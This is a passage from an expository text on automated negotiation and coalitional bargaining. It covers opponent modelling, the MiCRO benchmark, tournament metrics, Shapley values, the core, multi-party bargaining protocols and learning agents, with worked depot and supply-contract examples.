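| 5 | Buyer | 5.67 | B | Rejects E, proposes B |
| 6 | Supplier | 2.33 | A | Accepts B |

The companies agreed on contract B, but they nearly ended up with the wasteful contract E. The supplier's program proposed E on turn 4, and the buyer's program would have accepted it if it had been conceding faster.

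### Modelling the opponent

A program can avoid proposals like E if it has some idea of what the other side wants. In *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025) describe opponent modelling as a common part of modern strategies. In opponent modelling, the program infers the opponent's preferences from its behaviour, for example with Bayesian methods or machine learning.

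A Bayesian program starts with several hypotheses about the opponent and a probability for each. When it sees an offer $o$, it updates the probability of every hypothesis $h$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h\mid o)=\frac{P(o\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(o\mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

In a negotiation over price and delivery date, for example, a buyer's program might start with a probability of 0.5 that the supplier cares mainly about price and 0.5 that it cares mainly about delivery. The program also assumes that a supplier makes 80% of its concessions on the issue it cares less about. If the supplier concedes on delivery and holds its price, the probability that it cares mainly about price rises to 0.8, and a second such concession raises it to 0.94. The program can then choose, from the offers that are equally good for the buyer, one with a higher price and faster delivery, which this supplier is more likely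 to accept.

The 80% is an assumption about how the other program behaves, so the inference is only as reliable as that assumption. An opponent designed with such a model in mind could also hold firm on delivery for a few turns, even though delivery doesn't affect its payoff, and then request a concession in exchange for giving way.

### MiCRO

These refinements should give a program an advantage over one that knows nothing about its opponent. De Jonge tested this with MiCRO ("minimal concession in reply to new offers"), a very simple strategy he introduced in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark* (2022). ANAC is the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual contest between negotiating programs.

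Before the talks, MiCRO sorts all possible offers from best to worst for its own side. On each turn, it counts the different offers each side has made. If it has made no more than its opponent, it proposes the next offer on its list. Otherwise, it repeats one of its earlier offers, chosen at random. It never goes below its reservation value. It accepts an offer at least as good for its side as the worst offer it is currently willing to make.

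When both companies use MiCRO, the supply negotiation goes like this:

| Turn | Program | Different offers so far (own, other's) | Worst offer it is willing to make | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer | 0, 0 | A | Proposes A |
| 2 | Supplier | 0, 1 | D | Rejects A, proposes D |
| 3 | Buyer | 1, 1 | B | Rejects D, proposes B |
| 4 | Supplier | 1, 2 | C | Rejects B, proposes C |
| 5 | Buyer | 2, 2 | E | Rejects C, proposes E |
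| 6 | Supplier | 2, 3 | B | Rejects E, proposes B |
| 7 | Buyer | 3, 3 | C | Accepts B |

The companies sign B again, but they need a seventh turn. Under the original six-turn deadline they would have had no deal, because MiCRO does not take the deadline into account. If the supplier makes the first offer, they agree on B in five turns. The strategy suits negotiations with time for many offers.

MiCRO imitates its opponent by matching the number of new offers it makes, regardless of how much each one concedes. It therefore needs only a ranking of the contracts, not their utilities. This partly answers the doubt Jennings and colleagues raised about whether people can put numbers on their preferences, since ranking contracts is easier than scoring them. MiCRO also doesn't keep conceding to an opponent that refuses to move. If the supplier's program proposes only C, the buyer's program proposes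 A and B and then makes no new offers, so the supplier gets 1 when it could have had 6.

In de Jonge's experiments, MiCRO competed against top programs from several years of the competition and, according to Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues, consistently outperformed each of them. They add that a later proof showed MiCRO to be optimal within a certain class of strategies, under conditions that usually hold in the competition.

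Outside that class, a program may be able to exploit MiCRO. Suppose there were a sixth contract, F, worth 0 to both companies. On turn 6, the supplier's program could propose F instead of B. The buyer's program would reject F but count it as a new offer and move on to the next contract on its list, C. The supplier would accept C and get 8 instead of 6. To do this, the supplier has to know that it is facing MiCRO and that the buyer will refuse F.

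De Jonge concluded that the competition's traditional domains, meaning its sets of issues and preferences, may be too simple to show whether one program models its opponents better than another. If success on these domains depended on understanding the other side, a program that doesn't try to should have lost. The rival programs' models might also have been poor, and experiments on the same domains can't easily separate the two explanations. Either way, a good score on these domains is weak evidence that a program's opponent model is useful. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues recommend that anyone who still tests on them at least include MiCRO in the comparison. They stress that MiCRO's inventor intended it as a tool for analysis, not for practical use.

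### What the tournaments measure

Faratin and colleagues had already argued that theory alone could not show which tactics would succeed, because too many variables interact. In their experiments, a client and a server bargained over a single price. The researchers drew the price ranges at random, gave one program a single tactic, and ran that program against opponents that used various others.

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition applies the same idea to programs by different designers. The organisers set the protocol, the deadline and the domains, and every program plays every other. *Analysis of Learning Agents in Automated Negotiation* describes how the task has changed. In 2014 the organisers used domains with around $10^{30}$ possible deals, and utilities that were not simple weighted sums. MiCRO could not write out its list for a domain of that size. From 2015 they returned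 to smaller domains and weighted sums, but with more than two parties. In 2017 and 2018 they let programs learn from earlier encounters, though only over six repetitions with the same opponent and scenario.

The competition has traditionally ranked programs by average individual utility. This is the natural measure for a program that serves one party, and a designer can improve it at the expense of everyone else's programs. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues list several further measures:

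- the share of negotiations that end in agreement
- the sum of the parties' utilities
- the distance of the agreement from the nearest Pareto-optimal outcomes
- its distance from the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution
- the program's resistance to exploitation
- the time it takes to agree

Only the organisers can calculate how far an agreement is from the solutions defined by cooperative game theory, such as the Nash solution, because only they know all the parties' utilities. A program may therefore be marked on how close its agreements come to the Nash solution, even if it did not use that solution to choose its offers.

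The distance from the Nash solution can mislead on its own. If the buyer's utilities are divided by 11 and the supplier's by 9, so that each side's best contract is worth 1, the straight-line distance from B is 0.21 for E, 0.35 for C and 0.49 for A. E is the best of the three by this measure, although it is the only one that wastes utility for both companies. The distance from the Pareto-optimal outcomes would reveal this problem, since it is zero for A and C but not for E.

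Agreement rates are also a weak measure of how well a program negotiates. A program that gives in to everyone will nearly always reach a deal, but most of its deals will be bad for its owner.

### Whole strategies as moves

A tournament average also depends on who else takes part. Three of the time-based strategies are enough to show this. Call a program stubborn if $\beta=0.2$, steady if $\beta=1$ and eager if $\beta=5$. Under the six-turn protocol, they reach the following results, with the buyer's utility first:

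| | Stubborn supplier | Steady supplier | Eager supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stubborn buyer** | No deal (3, 1) | A (11, 3) | A (11, 3) |
| **Steady buyer** | B (7, 6) | B (7, 6) | A (11, 3) |
| **Eager buyer** | C (4, 8) | E (5, 5) | E (5, 5) |

The stubborn supplier averages 5 against all three buyers and the steady one averages 4.67, so the stubborn supplier would win a tournament. Without the eager buyer, the stubborn supplier would average 3.5 and the steady one 4.5. The ranking of the two suppliers therefore depends on whether the tournament includes the eager buyer, which the stubborn supplier happens to exploit.

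In empirical game-theoretic analysis, the researcher treats the same table as a new game in which each player makes a single move, choosing a whole program. The payoffs come from running the programs against each other, usually many times and on many domains. The researcher then looks for Nash equilibria of this game, which involves only the programs in the table rather than the huge number of strategies possible in the original negotiation.

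Two steady programs sign B, but they are not in equilibrium, because the buyer would do better to switch to the stubborn program and get A. A steady buyer and a stubborn supplier are in equilibrium and sign B. A stubborn buyer is in equilibrium with either a steady or an eager supplier, and signs A with both. Like the equilibria of the full game, these equilibria don't determine how the companies should divide the gains. The analysis does rule out the eager buyer, which is never a best reply to any supplier program in the table.

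The two ways of judging programs produced very different results for MiCRO. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report that it finished 9th of 19 in the 2022 competition. A later analysis of the same entries found that it formed the best empirical Nash equilibrium among them, meaning that if everyone had submitted MiCRO, nobody would have gained by switching to one of the other 18 programs. In the 2023 competition, MiCRO finished second of 15.

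Whether the average or the equilibrium matters more depends on the future opponents. A company that expects to meet the same mixture of programs as in the tournament should care about the average. If its competitors can see the results and replace their programs, the equilibrium is the better guide, because programs that win by exploiting weak opponents will soon run out of them. But an empirical equilibrium only takes into account the programs that were tested, so a new one that can trick MiCRO with worthless offers might break it.

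This method takes its equilibrium from non-cooperative theory, but it doesn't show that a program plays the negotiation itself optimally. It doesn't require proof that stubbornness is credible on turn 5, or that the steady program's curve is the best reply to any particular strategy. Designers invented the curves and counting rules, rather than taking them from either branch of game theory, because they needed moves that a program could compute from its own preferences and the offers it had seen.

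### Programs that learn, and language models

Designers have also begun to use computers to search for strategies. In *Learning in Automated Negotiation*, Renting (2025) develops three methods. The simplest automatically tunes a strategy's settings, which designers used to do by hand. The second keeps a portfolio of strategies and selects among them. The third trains a whole strategy by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It uses graph neural networks, which process data as connected nodes. Renting considers the third method especially promising because it reduces bias from human designers.

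The choice of opponents and domains matters even more when a program learns. A program trained to raise its average utility against the entries in the table above would learn to take A from eager suppliers. It would learn to propose fair contracts only if its opponents punished greed or its designer included fairness in the reward.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein thought programs suited game theory because the designer fixes their behaviour in advance. But a company that sends a large language model to negotiate writes a prompt, and can't list what the model will do after every possible history, so researchers have to measure its strategy. The model may also answer the same offer differently on two occasions, and the other side can try to influence it with words as well as offers.

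*TERMS-Bench* mostly measures individual performance in this sense. The simulated counterpart's private settings are fixed, so the test can show how well a model infers them and whether it respects its own reservation value. It can't show whether two models are in equilibrium, because the counterpart doesn't look for a better strategy of its own. A negotiation over price alone also leaves little room to test joint gains. If both sides value money in proportion to its amount, every price between their limits produces the same total, and value is lost only when they miss a deal. Testing whether a model can avoid contracts like E requires several issues that the two sides weigh differently.

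A researcher could apply empirical game-theoretic analysis to language models by using different models, or different prompts for one model, as the rows and columns of the payoff table. The result would be less durable than for hand-written programs, because anyone can write a new prompt in a few minutes, and every new prompt is another strategy that might upset the equilibrium.

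## Negotiation among three or more parties

A buyer and a supplier either sign a contract together or receive their reservation values. When a third party joins, two of the three can sign a deal that leaves the other out. An agent then has to choose its partners as well as its terms, and its payoff without an agreement depends on what the others agree to.

Suppose three haulage companies each use a program to negotiate over sharing a depot. A company on its own saves nothing. Any two that share a depot save $8,000 a month between them, and all three together would save $9,000 a month in total. They can divide the savings as they like, and each values money in proportion to its amount.

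### Stable divisions and fair ones

The characteristic function $v$ gives, for every coalition $S$, the total $v(S)$ that its members can secure by agreeing among themselves. For the depot, it is

$$v(\{i\})=0,\qquad v(\{i,j\})=8,\qquad v(\{1,2,3\})=9.$$

This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's simpler form, which fits because the companies can pay each other. The total is largest when all three join, so it seems natural to expect them all to sign. In *Binding Agreements II*, Ray (2006) traces this expectation to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that negotiations over binding agreements always end efficiently.

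Cooperative game theorists mainly use two concepts, the core and the Shapley value, to predict or recommend a division. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) treats the core mainly as a prediction and the Shapley value mainly as a recommendation.

**The core.** This is the set of divisions of $v(N)$, the worth of the coalition $N$ of all the agents, that no coalition can improve on by leaving. In symbols, a division $x$ is in the core if its shares add up to $v(N)$ and, for every coalition $S$,

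$$\sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge v(S).$$

For the buyer and the supplier, the same idea selects contracts A, B and C, the three that are both individually rational and Pareto-optimal.

In the depot game, stability requires that every pair get at least 8:

$$x_1+x_2\ge 8,\qquad x_1+x_3\ge 8,\qquad x_2+x_3\ge 8.$$

Adding these up counts each share twice, so the three shares must total at least 12. The companies have only 9, so the core is empty. Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* gives the general rule for this kind of game. If every pair earns $a$ and all three together earn $b$, the core is non-empty exactly when $b\ge 3a/2$.

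When the core is empty, someone can always outbid the current proposal, and only signing a binding agreement stops the bidding. If the three agents plan to take 3 each, agents 1 and 2 can leave and take 4 each. Agent 3 can then offer agent 1 a share of 5 and keep 3. Agent 2, who now has nothing, can offer agent 3 a share of 4 and keep 4.

**The Shapley value.** Lloyd Shapley proposed this solution in 1953. Imagine that the agents join one at a time, in random order, and that each receives whatever it adds to the total. Agent $i$'s Shapley value is its average receipt over all the orders:

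$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr].$$

At the depot, the first company to join adds 0, the second adds 8 and the third adds 1. Each company is equally likely to be first, second or third, so each has a Shapley value of (0 + 8 + 1)/3 = 3.

Shapley derived the formula from four axioms. The first requires the shares to add up to $v(N)$. The second gives equal shares to agents who contribute the same to every coalition, and the third gives nothing to an agent who contributes nothing to any coalition. The fourth requires each agent's share in the sum of two games to equal the sum of its shares in the two. Serrano finds little moral content in the fourth axiom, which mainly keeps the calculation simple. But H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that the third and fourth axioms can be replaced by the requirement that an agent's share depend only on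 what it adds to each coalition.

Because the three companies are interchangeable, almost any fair rule would give them 3 each. The core and the Shapley value give different divisions in a less symmetric game. Suppose a buyer needs one delivery, either of two identical suppliers can make it, and the deal is worth 8 in total. If one supplier were to get anything, the buyer and the other supplier could make the deal without it and share that amount, so the only division in the core gives the buyer all 8. The Shapley value gives the buyer 5.33 and each supplier 1.33. In Ray's version of this example, people own left or right gloves, and the core gives everything to the owners of the scarcer kind. The core describes the result of competition between the suppliers, whether or not anyone considers it fair.

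### Offers to a chosen partner

Neither concept includes rules for who proposes what. *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining* (Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues, 1993) adds them by extending Rubinstein's alternating offers to any number of agents. One agent names a coalition that includes itself and proposes a division of that coalition's worth. The other members respond one after another. If they all accept, the coalition divides its worth as proposed and leaves the negotiation. Otherwise, the first agent to refuse makes the next proposal, and the delay multiplies all payoffs by a discount factor $\delta$.

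To keep the analysis manageable, Chatterjee and colleagues concentrate on stationary equilibria, in which an agent's strategy ignores the history of the talks and depends only on who is still there and what is on offer. Let $w$ be what an agent gets as proposer in the depot game. A partner who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets $w$ one round later, so it accepts anything worth at least $\delta w$ today. If the proposer invites one partner,

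$$w=8-\delta w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{8}{1+\delta}.$$

This is Rubinstein's solution for a pie of size 8. With $\delta=0.9$, the proposer keeps 4.21 and the partner gets 3.79. Including the third company would raise the total by only 1, but that company would also demand 3.79, leaving the proposer with just 1.42. The proposer does better with one partner whenever $\delta$ is above 1/7. As the agents become more patient, the pair's shares approach 4 each, while the third company gets nothing and the total remains 1 less than all three could have earned together.

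This calculation fits the general results. Chatterjee and colleagues show that inefficient subcoalitions can form in equilibrium and prove that efficient stationary payoffs converge to a point in the core as $\delta$ approaches 1. The depot game has an empty core, so patient agents can't have an efficient stationary equilibrium. If the three companies could save 15 together, a proposer would pay the third company enough to join, and each would get about 5, which is a core division. With patient agents, full agreement replaces agreement between pairs at a total saving of 12, which is also where the core stops being empty.

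Coase's argument fails here because the proposer cares about its own share, not the total. The waste also occurs only if the pair's departure is final. In the bargaining model of *A Theory of Negotiations and Formation of Coalitions*, coalitions continue to negotiate as long as there are gains from trade. Two companies that had already signed could then approach the third, since all three could gain from the remaining 1. If they gave the third company half of it, the pair would have 8.5 and the third company 0.5.

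But being able to keep dealing doesn't guarantee efficiency. *Bargaining and Buyout* (Lee, 2013) studies agents who buy each other's resources and rights with upfront payments. Given a condition on the discount factor, no efficient stationary equilibrium exists if some coalition smaller than the whole group has a positive worth and some agent adds to the worth of the whole group. The depot game meets both requirements, and would still meet them if the three companies could save 15.

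The split within the pair also depends on how the proposer is chosen. In *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, Compte and Jehiel (2010) choose the proposer at random in every period and allow only one team to form. Under these rules, an agent at the depot that refuses an offer is no longer sure of proposing next. If every proposer picks its partner at random, an agent expects one third of 8, or 2.67, from another round. A patient partner therefore accepts about 2.67 and the proposer keeps about 5.33, twice as much, although the same pair forms and wastes the same 1.

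### Offers that need everyone

Hart and Mas-Colell (1996), in *Bargaining and Value*, designed a procedure that leads to the Shapley value. A randomly chosen agent proposes a division of the whole group's worth, which takes effect only if every other agent accepts it. If any agent refuses, the same agents continue negotiating with probability $q$. With probability $1-q$, the proposer leaves with nothing, and the remaining agents can divide only what they can earn without it.

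Take $q=0.9$ at the depot. If a proposer leaves, the two remaining companies have 8 to divide and expect 4 each. If nobody leaves, each company expects 3 from the next round. A company that refuses an offer therefore expects

$$0.9\times 3+0.1\times 4=3.1.$$

The proposer has to offer 3.1 to each of the other two companies and keeps 2.8. This is less than they get, but more than the 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 it could expect after a refusal. Each company's average payoff across the three possible proposers is (2.8 + 3.1 + 3.1)/3 = 3, which is its Shapley value.

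Each agent's average share is the same for every $q$ below 1, although the proposer's share changes with $q$. When $q=0$, a refused proposer always leaves, so the proposer has to offer the others 4 each and keeps 1, which is what it adds as the last to join. As $q$ approaches 1, everyone's share approaches 3, whoever proposes. The rule about leaving makes each agent's share depend on its contribution, which helps to explain why the average shares match Shapley's formula.

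The expulsion rule matters more in the game with one buyer and two suppliers. The procedure gives the buyer 5.33 on average, because the buyer and one supplier can still make the whole 8 if the other supplier leaves, while the suppliers have nothing to divide without a customer. If all three still had to agree but nobody ever had to leave, three equally patient agents would expect 2.67 each.

The procedures lead to different results at the depot, even when all the agents are very patient:

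| Who proposes, and who must accept | Shares | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The agent who refused proposes next; only the chosen partners must accept | 4, 4, 0 | 8 |
| Chance picks each proposer; only the chosen partners must accept | 5.33, 2.67, 0 | 8 |
| Chance picks each proposer; everyone must accept, and a refused proposer may have to leave | 3, 3, 3 | 9 |

All three rows have the same characteristic function, which lists what each coalition could earn. It doesn't determine which coalition will form or how its members will divide the money. Those outcomes also depend on who may propose a deal, who must consent to it, and what happens after a refusal.

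Before the talks start, every company should prefer the unanimity procedure. If chance decides who proposes and who gets an invitation, each company expects 3 from unanimity and 2.67 from either of the other two procedures. But once the talks are under way, any two companies would gain by making a separate deal, so the companies need to bind themselves to unanimity beforehand to get its benefit.

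All of these results assume that everyone knows what each coalition is worth and that strategies are stationary. Without stationarity, a wide range of divisions can be subgame-perfect when three or more patient agents must all agree, since the agents can punish anyone who deviates by changing the shares in later rounds. Serrano reports that Krishna and Serrano (1995) studied when Hart and Mas-Colell's result holds without stationarity.

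When the core isn't empty, Compte and Jehiel define the coalitional Nash bargaining solution as the division in the core with the largest product of payoffs. They prove that any efficient stationary equilibrium of their game approaches this division as players become more patient. Suppose agents 1 and 2 could save 8 as a pair, while the other pairs could save nothing. Dividing the total saving of 9 equally gives the largest product overall, but agents 1 and 2 would then have 6 between them and could get 8 by leaving. The division in the core with the largest product is 4, 4 and 1.

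Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, also treat coalitions' outside options as limits on the agreement rather than as amounts to subtract from payoffs before multiplying them. Subtracting them would give agents 1 and 2 their 4 each and then divide the remaining 1 three ways, leaving agent 3 with 0.33. If the pair's 8 is only a limit, agent 3 gets all of the remaining 1. Similarly, an outside job is a limit if the bargainer can choose to leave for it, but is subtracted if a breakdown in talks would force the bargainer into it.

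### When outsiders matter

The characteristic function also assumes that a coalition's worth doesn't depend on what players outside it do. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Chan, 2024) treats the function as a summary of an underlying non-cooperative game, and some games can't be summarized so briefly.

Suppose three producers sell the same good, have no costs, and choose their quantities separately. The price is 12 minus the total quantity. In equilibrium, each sells 3 units and earns 9. If two of them agree to act as one seller, the pair earns 16 between them, and so does the outsider. If all three act as one, they earn 36 in total. A single producer is therefore worth 9 if the other two compete and 16 if they cooperate. Representing this requires a partition function, which gives a coalition's worth for every way the outsiders might group themselves.

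Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided the problem by defining a coalition's worth as what it could guarantee itself if the outsiders tried to hurt it. A single producer would be worth 0, because the other two could flood the market and push the price to zero. Ray objects that outsiders have no reason to be so "bloodthirsty", since they would ruin themselves too.

How much a producer should expect depends on how the others would respond if it left. If the three share the 36 equally, each gets 12. A producer that leaves could earn 16, but only if the other two stay together, and they would then earn 8 each when they could earn 9 each by separating. If they separate, the producer that left also earns 9, less than its equal share of 12. The core doesn't account for what happens after a coalition leaves, and Ray turns to explicit bargaining models because of difficulties like this.

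### Protocols and programs for many parties

Designers of negotiating programs can avoid this issue by requiring unanimity. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition did so when it moved beyond two parties in 2015. Agents took turns, and an offer became an agreement only if everyone accepted it. Under this rule, the 8 that two haulage companies could save without the third has no effect on the talks.

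De Jonge and Carles Sierra took the opposite approach in their 2015 article on NB3, a negotiation algorithm for many agents. Under their unstructured protocol, any agent can propose a deal to any subset of the others at any time, and the deal becomes binding once all its members have accepted. In their test problem, travelling salesmen can exchange cities to shorten their routes. Two salesmen may find a swap that doesn't affect a third, so requiring the third one's consent would make little sense. There are too many possible exchanges to list, so each agent searches for promising ones during the negotiation. It keeps one target for its own utility and another for the utility it will leave to others.

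Timing would be crucial at the depot under this protocol. Suppose agent 1 proposes 3 each, and agent 2 replies by offering agent 1 an equal split of 8. If agent 1 accepts at once, the pair's deal is binding, and agent 3's acceptance of the first proposal comes too late. A faster program in agent 3's place could have offered agent 1 a share of 5. Because the order of moves is not fixed, the agents also cannot reason backwards from a last turn.

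Multi-party bargaining remains the more specialised topic. De Jonge did not add a chapter on it to his textbook until August 2026, after chapters on opponent modelling, game theory and evaluation.

Other computer scientists have started with coalitions rather than offers. Goradia's (2007) doctoral dissertation, *Automated Negotiations Among Autonomous Agents In Negotiation Networks*, defines the automated negotiation problem as a characteristic-function game. More than two agents, each working for its own owner, have to settle which groups form and how each group divides its revenue. Each agent can commit to at most one group, and all of them know what every group is worth.

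Finding the best grouping is already hard. Three agents can group themselves in 5 ways, ten agents in 115,975 ways, and fifteen in about 1.4 billion. Goradia therefore uses an approximate algorithm called PACT, in which the agents first negotiate over payoffs in repeated rounds and then select a set of coalitions. In simulations, PACT found the grouping with the highest social welfare in 96% of cases and the highest total revenue in 97%. After ten rounds, it had reached 90% of the best allocation it eventually found. When the core wasn't empty, it also found a division in the core.

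For games like the depot, where the core is empty, Goradia provides a second algorithm that computes the nucleolus. A coalition's complaint is the amount by which it could improve on its members' current shares. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. If the three companies get 3 each, every pair has a complaint of 8 − 6 = 2, and any other division of the 9 gives some pair a larger one. The nucleolus always exists for such games, but it doesn't make the agreement safe, because any two companies would still gain 2 by leaving together.

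Goradia's assumption that every agent knows every coalition's worth is the hardest to meet in practice, because companies often have to guess how useful a partner will be. Georgios Chalkiadakis and Craig Boutilier dropped this assumption in work that began in 2004. In their model, agents are uncertain about one another's abilities, form coalitions repeatedly, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule after seeing how well each coalition did.

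An agent in this position has a reason to try partners who look worse. Suppose agent 1 knows that working with agent 2 earns 8 a month. Working with agent 3 would earn 12 a month with probability 1/4 and 4 with probability 3/4, an average of 6. Agent 2 is the better partner for a single month. Over ten months, staying with agent 2 earns 80, while trying agent 3 for one month and then keeping the better partner earns 6 + 9 × (0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 8) = 87 on average. Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that the Bayesian calculations in this approach require a lot of computation.

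### Learning to form a team

Bachrach and colleagues at DeepMind instead let agents learn by trial and error. The agents play weighted voting games, in which each agent has a weight and a team wins a fixed reward if its weights add up to at least a quota. Weights can be a poor guide to bargaining power. If three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats in a parliament and a government needs 50, any two parties can govern, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

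The experiments used five agents, a quota of 15, and random weights that averaged 6. In the first environment, Propose-Accept, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a division of the reward. If every member accepts, the game ends and agents outside the team get nothing. If any member declines, the game either moves to a new round or ends with no reward for anyone. The agents trained together for 500,000 games on 150 sets of weights and were tested on 50 new sets.

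Bachrach and colleagues compared the learners, which had learned only from experience, with two hand-written bots. One bot divides the reward in proportion to the members' weights, and the other in proportion to their Shapley values. A learner in a group of learners won about 20% of the reward on average. In the same position, the weight-based bot won 17.8% and the Shapley-based bot 18.5%. The researchers call these bots simple and accept that careful engineering could produce stronger ones.

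On average, the learners won close to their Shapley values. The match was weaker for unequal weights, where strong agents won more than weak ones but by less than the Shapley value predicts. To test whether the networks were able to compute the values, the researchers trained a smaller network on the correct values, and it learned to predict them accurately. The negotiating agents also deviated in the same way even when they could see everyone's Shapley value. The cause therefore seems to be the protocol, or the difficulty of learning while all the other agents are learning too.

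The match is less striking than it sounds. The weights are so similar that many Shapley values are close to one fifth, and agents with equal luck would average about the same. The figures are also averages over thousands of games. In any single game, a team takes the whole reward and the agents outside it get nothing, so the learners may never agree on the Shapley division itself.

Bachrach and colleagues also calculated an equilibrium for a version of Propose-Accept with a fixed number of rounds. In one example, two agents have weights of 0.4, three have weights of 0.2, the quota is 1, and the reward is 20 units. In the last round, anyone will accept 1 unit, so a heavy agent that gets to propose offers two partners 1 unit each and keeps 18. Working backwards through ten rounds gives each heavy agent an expected 31.5% of the reward and each light one 12.4%, compared with Shapley values of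 30% and 13.3%. The equilibrium figures change with the number of rounds, unlike the Shapley values.

In the second environment, Team Patches, the agents move around a 15 by 15 grid. To form a team, they have to stand on the same coloured patch and set demands that add up to no more than the reward. Average winnings again followed the Shapley values. The researchers then moved the heaviest agent's starting point away from the patches, one square at a time, up to ten squares. Its Shapley value stayed the same, because the weights and the quota had not changed, but its share fell sharply because the others had time to form a team before it arrived.

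Language models have made it possible for programs to negotiate with many parties in something closer to ordinary conversation. In 2022, researchers at Meta presented Cicero, a program for the seven-player board game Diplomacy that combines a language model with a planning system. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human players' average. Cicero proposes joint moves and arranges alliances in private messages, but the rules of Diplomacy don't enforce promises, so an ally can attack on the next turn. These alliances are therefore not coalitions in the sense of cooperative game theory.

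## Why the two literatures stay apart

Computer scientists who study coalitions routinely use the core and the Shapley value. Those who write programs that negotiate contracts seldom use either, and they usually treat automated negotiation as a separate field. The separation may reflect a real difference in what the two groups study. It may also come from where researchers trained, which conferences they attend and which papers they read.

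### How far apart they are

De Jonge released the first three chapters of his textbook in May 2025 and has added five more since, none of them mainly about cooperative theory. He did not add a section on bargaining solutions until April 2026.

*Principles of Automated Negotiation* (Fatima, Kraus and Wooldridge, 2015), an older textbook, has a similar balance. It doesn't reach the axiomatic approach until chapter 11 of 14, and gives it 14 of the 234 pages of main text. The chapter on negotiations among many parties covers auctions and matching, and the chapter on related topics covers voting, argumentation and fair division. No chapter or section heading mentions coalitions, the core or the Shapley value. Fatima and colleagues say they included the axiomatic chapter, despite its limited use for designing agents, to introduce the main ideas and to show that strategic models can lead to nearly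 the same outcomes.

Wooldridge worked on both subjects and wrote about them in separate books, so ignorance can't explain these choices. He had already published a book on computing the solutions of cooperative games, *Computational Aspects of Cooperative Game Theory* (2011), with Georgios Chalkiadakis and Edith Elkind.

The research community that studies autonomous agents and multi-agent systems covers both topics. Its negotiation researchers have their own workshop and competition, and *Complex Automated Negotiations* collects papers from both. Coalition researchers have their own surveys. The computer scientist Stéphane Airiau combines a tutorial on cooperative game theory with a review of its uses in multi-agent systems, and points out that coalition members must negotiate a fair division of what they earn. Handbooks of negotiation research also tend to cover cooperative theory, non-cooperative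 bargaining and software agents in separate chapters.

Economists keep similar divisions. Their standard subject codes are C71 for cooperative games, C72 for non-cooperative games and C78 for bargaining theory. A paper can have several codes. For example, the survey *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information* (Forges and Serrano, 2011) is filed under both C71 and C72.

A count of citations between automated negotiation and cooperative game theory would measure the gap best, but the nearest evidence comes from economics. In *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019) call the axiomatic and non-cooperative strands of research on bargaining with private information "surprisingly disconnected". They found that two surveys of the subject, published in 1993 and 2002, do not cite its two main axiomatic papers. Two surveys are a small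 sample, but they suggest that computer scientists inherited part of the gap from economics.

### Private information

The most common explanation is that cooperative models usually take everyone's utilities as known, while a negotiating program knows only its own and so can't compute the Nash solution. This can't be the whole reason, because cooperative theorists have worked on the case of private utilities since at least 1972.

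Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, used both branches of game theory to extend Nash's solution to players with different possible types. A type is one possible version of a player, such as a supplier with low costs or one with high costs. Each player knows its own type, and everyone knows how likely the other types are. Harsanyi and Selten wrote down an explicit bargaining game and found the payoffs that the players could reach in a particularly stable kind of equilibrium. They then used axioms to select the point in that set with the largest generalised Nash product.

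De Clippel and colleagues compare this solution with a later one by Roger Myerson, using an example in which a laptop manufacturer and a chip supplier bargain over future profits. The manufacturer knows whether its other components will be old or new, and the supplier knows the same about its chip. Each thinks the other's hardware is equally likely to be old or new. The manufacturer is risk-neutral and the supplier is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its money. Everyone will see the hardware before the money is paid out, so the contract can specify a different payment for each case. The last three columns of the table give the payment to the supplier in millions of dollars, and the manufacturer keeps the rest.

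| Components | Chip | Profit | Nash's rule in each case | Harsanyi and Selten | Myerson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 12 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Old | New | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| New | Old | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| New | New | 15 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Applying Nash's ordinary rule in each case wastes utility. A supplier with an old chip gets 4 or 3, depending on the manufacturer's components, which it can't see. It would rather have 3.5 for certain, and a supplier with a new chip would rather have 4.5 for certain. The manufacturer expects 8 under all three contracts, whichever components it has, so it loses nothing by bearing the risk. Myerson's solution gives the supplier these certain amounts. Harsanyi and Selten's also removes the risk, but it pays the supplier the same for an old chip as for a new one.

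De Clippel and colleagues also describe a bargaining game that supports Myerson's version. Each side proposes a contract, then privately decides whether to insist on it or be willing to accept the other side's. If neither insists, one of the two contracts is chosen at random. If only one side insists, it probably gets its contract, but the talks may fail. If both insist, the talks fail. Under fairly mild conditions, as the risk of failure from one-sided insistence shrinks, the efficient outcomes approached by equilibria in which neither side insists are Myerson's solutions.

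In the laptop example, the private information eventually becomes known. A buyer's maximum price usually doesn't, so the parties can make a contract depend on it only if the buyer has a reason to report it honestly.

### A theorem about every protocol

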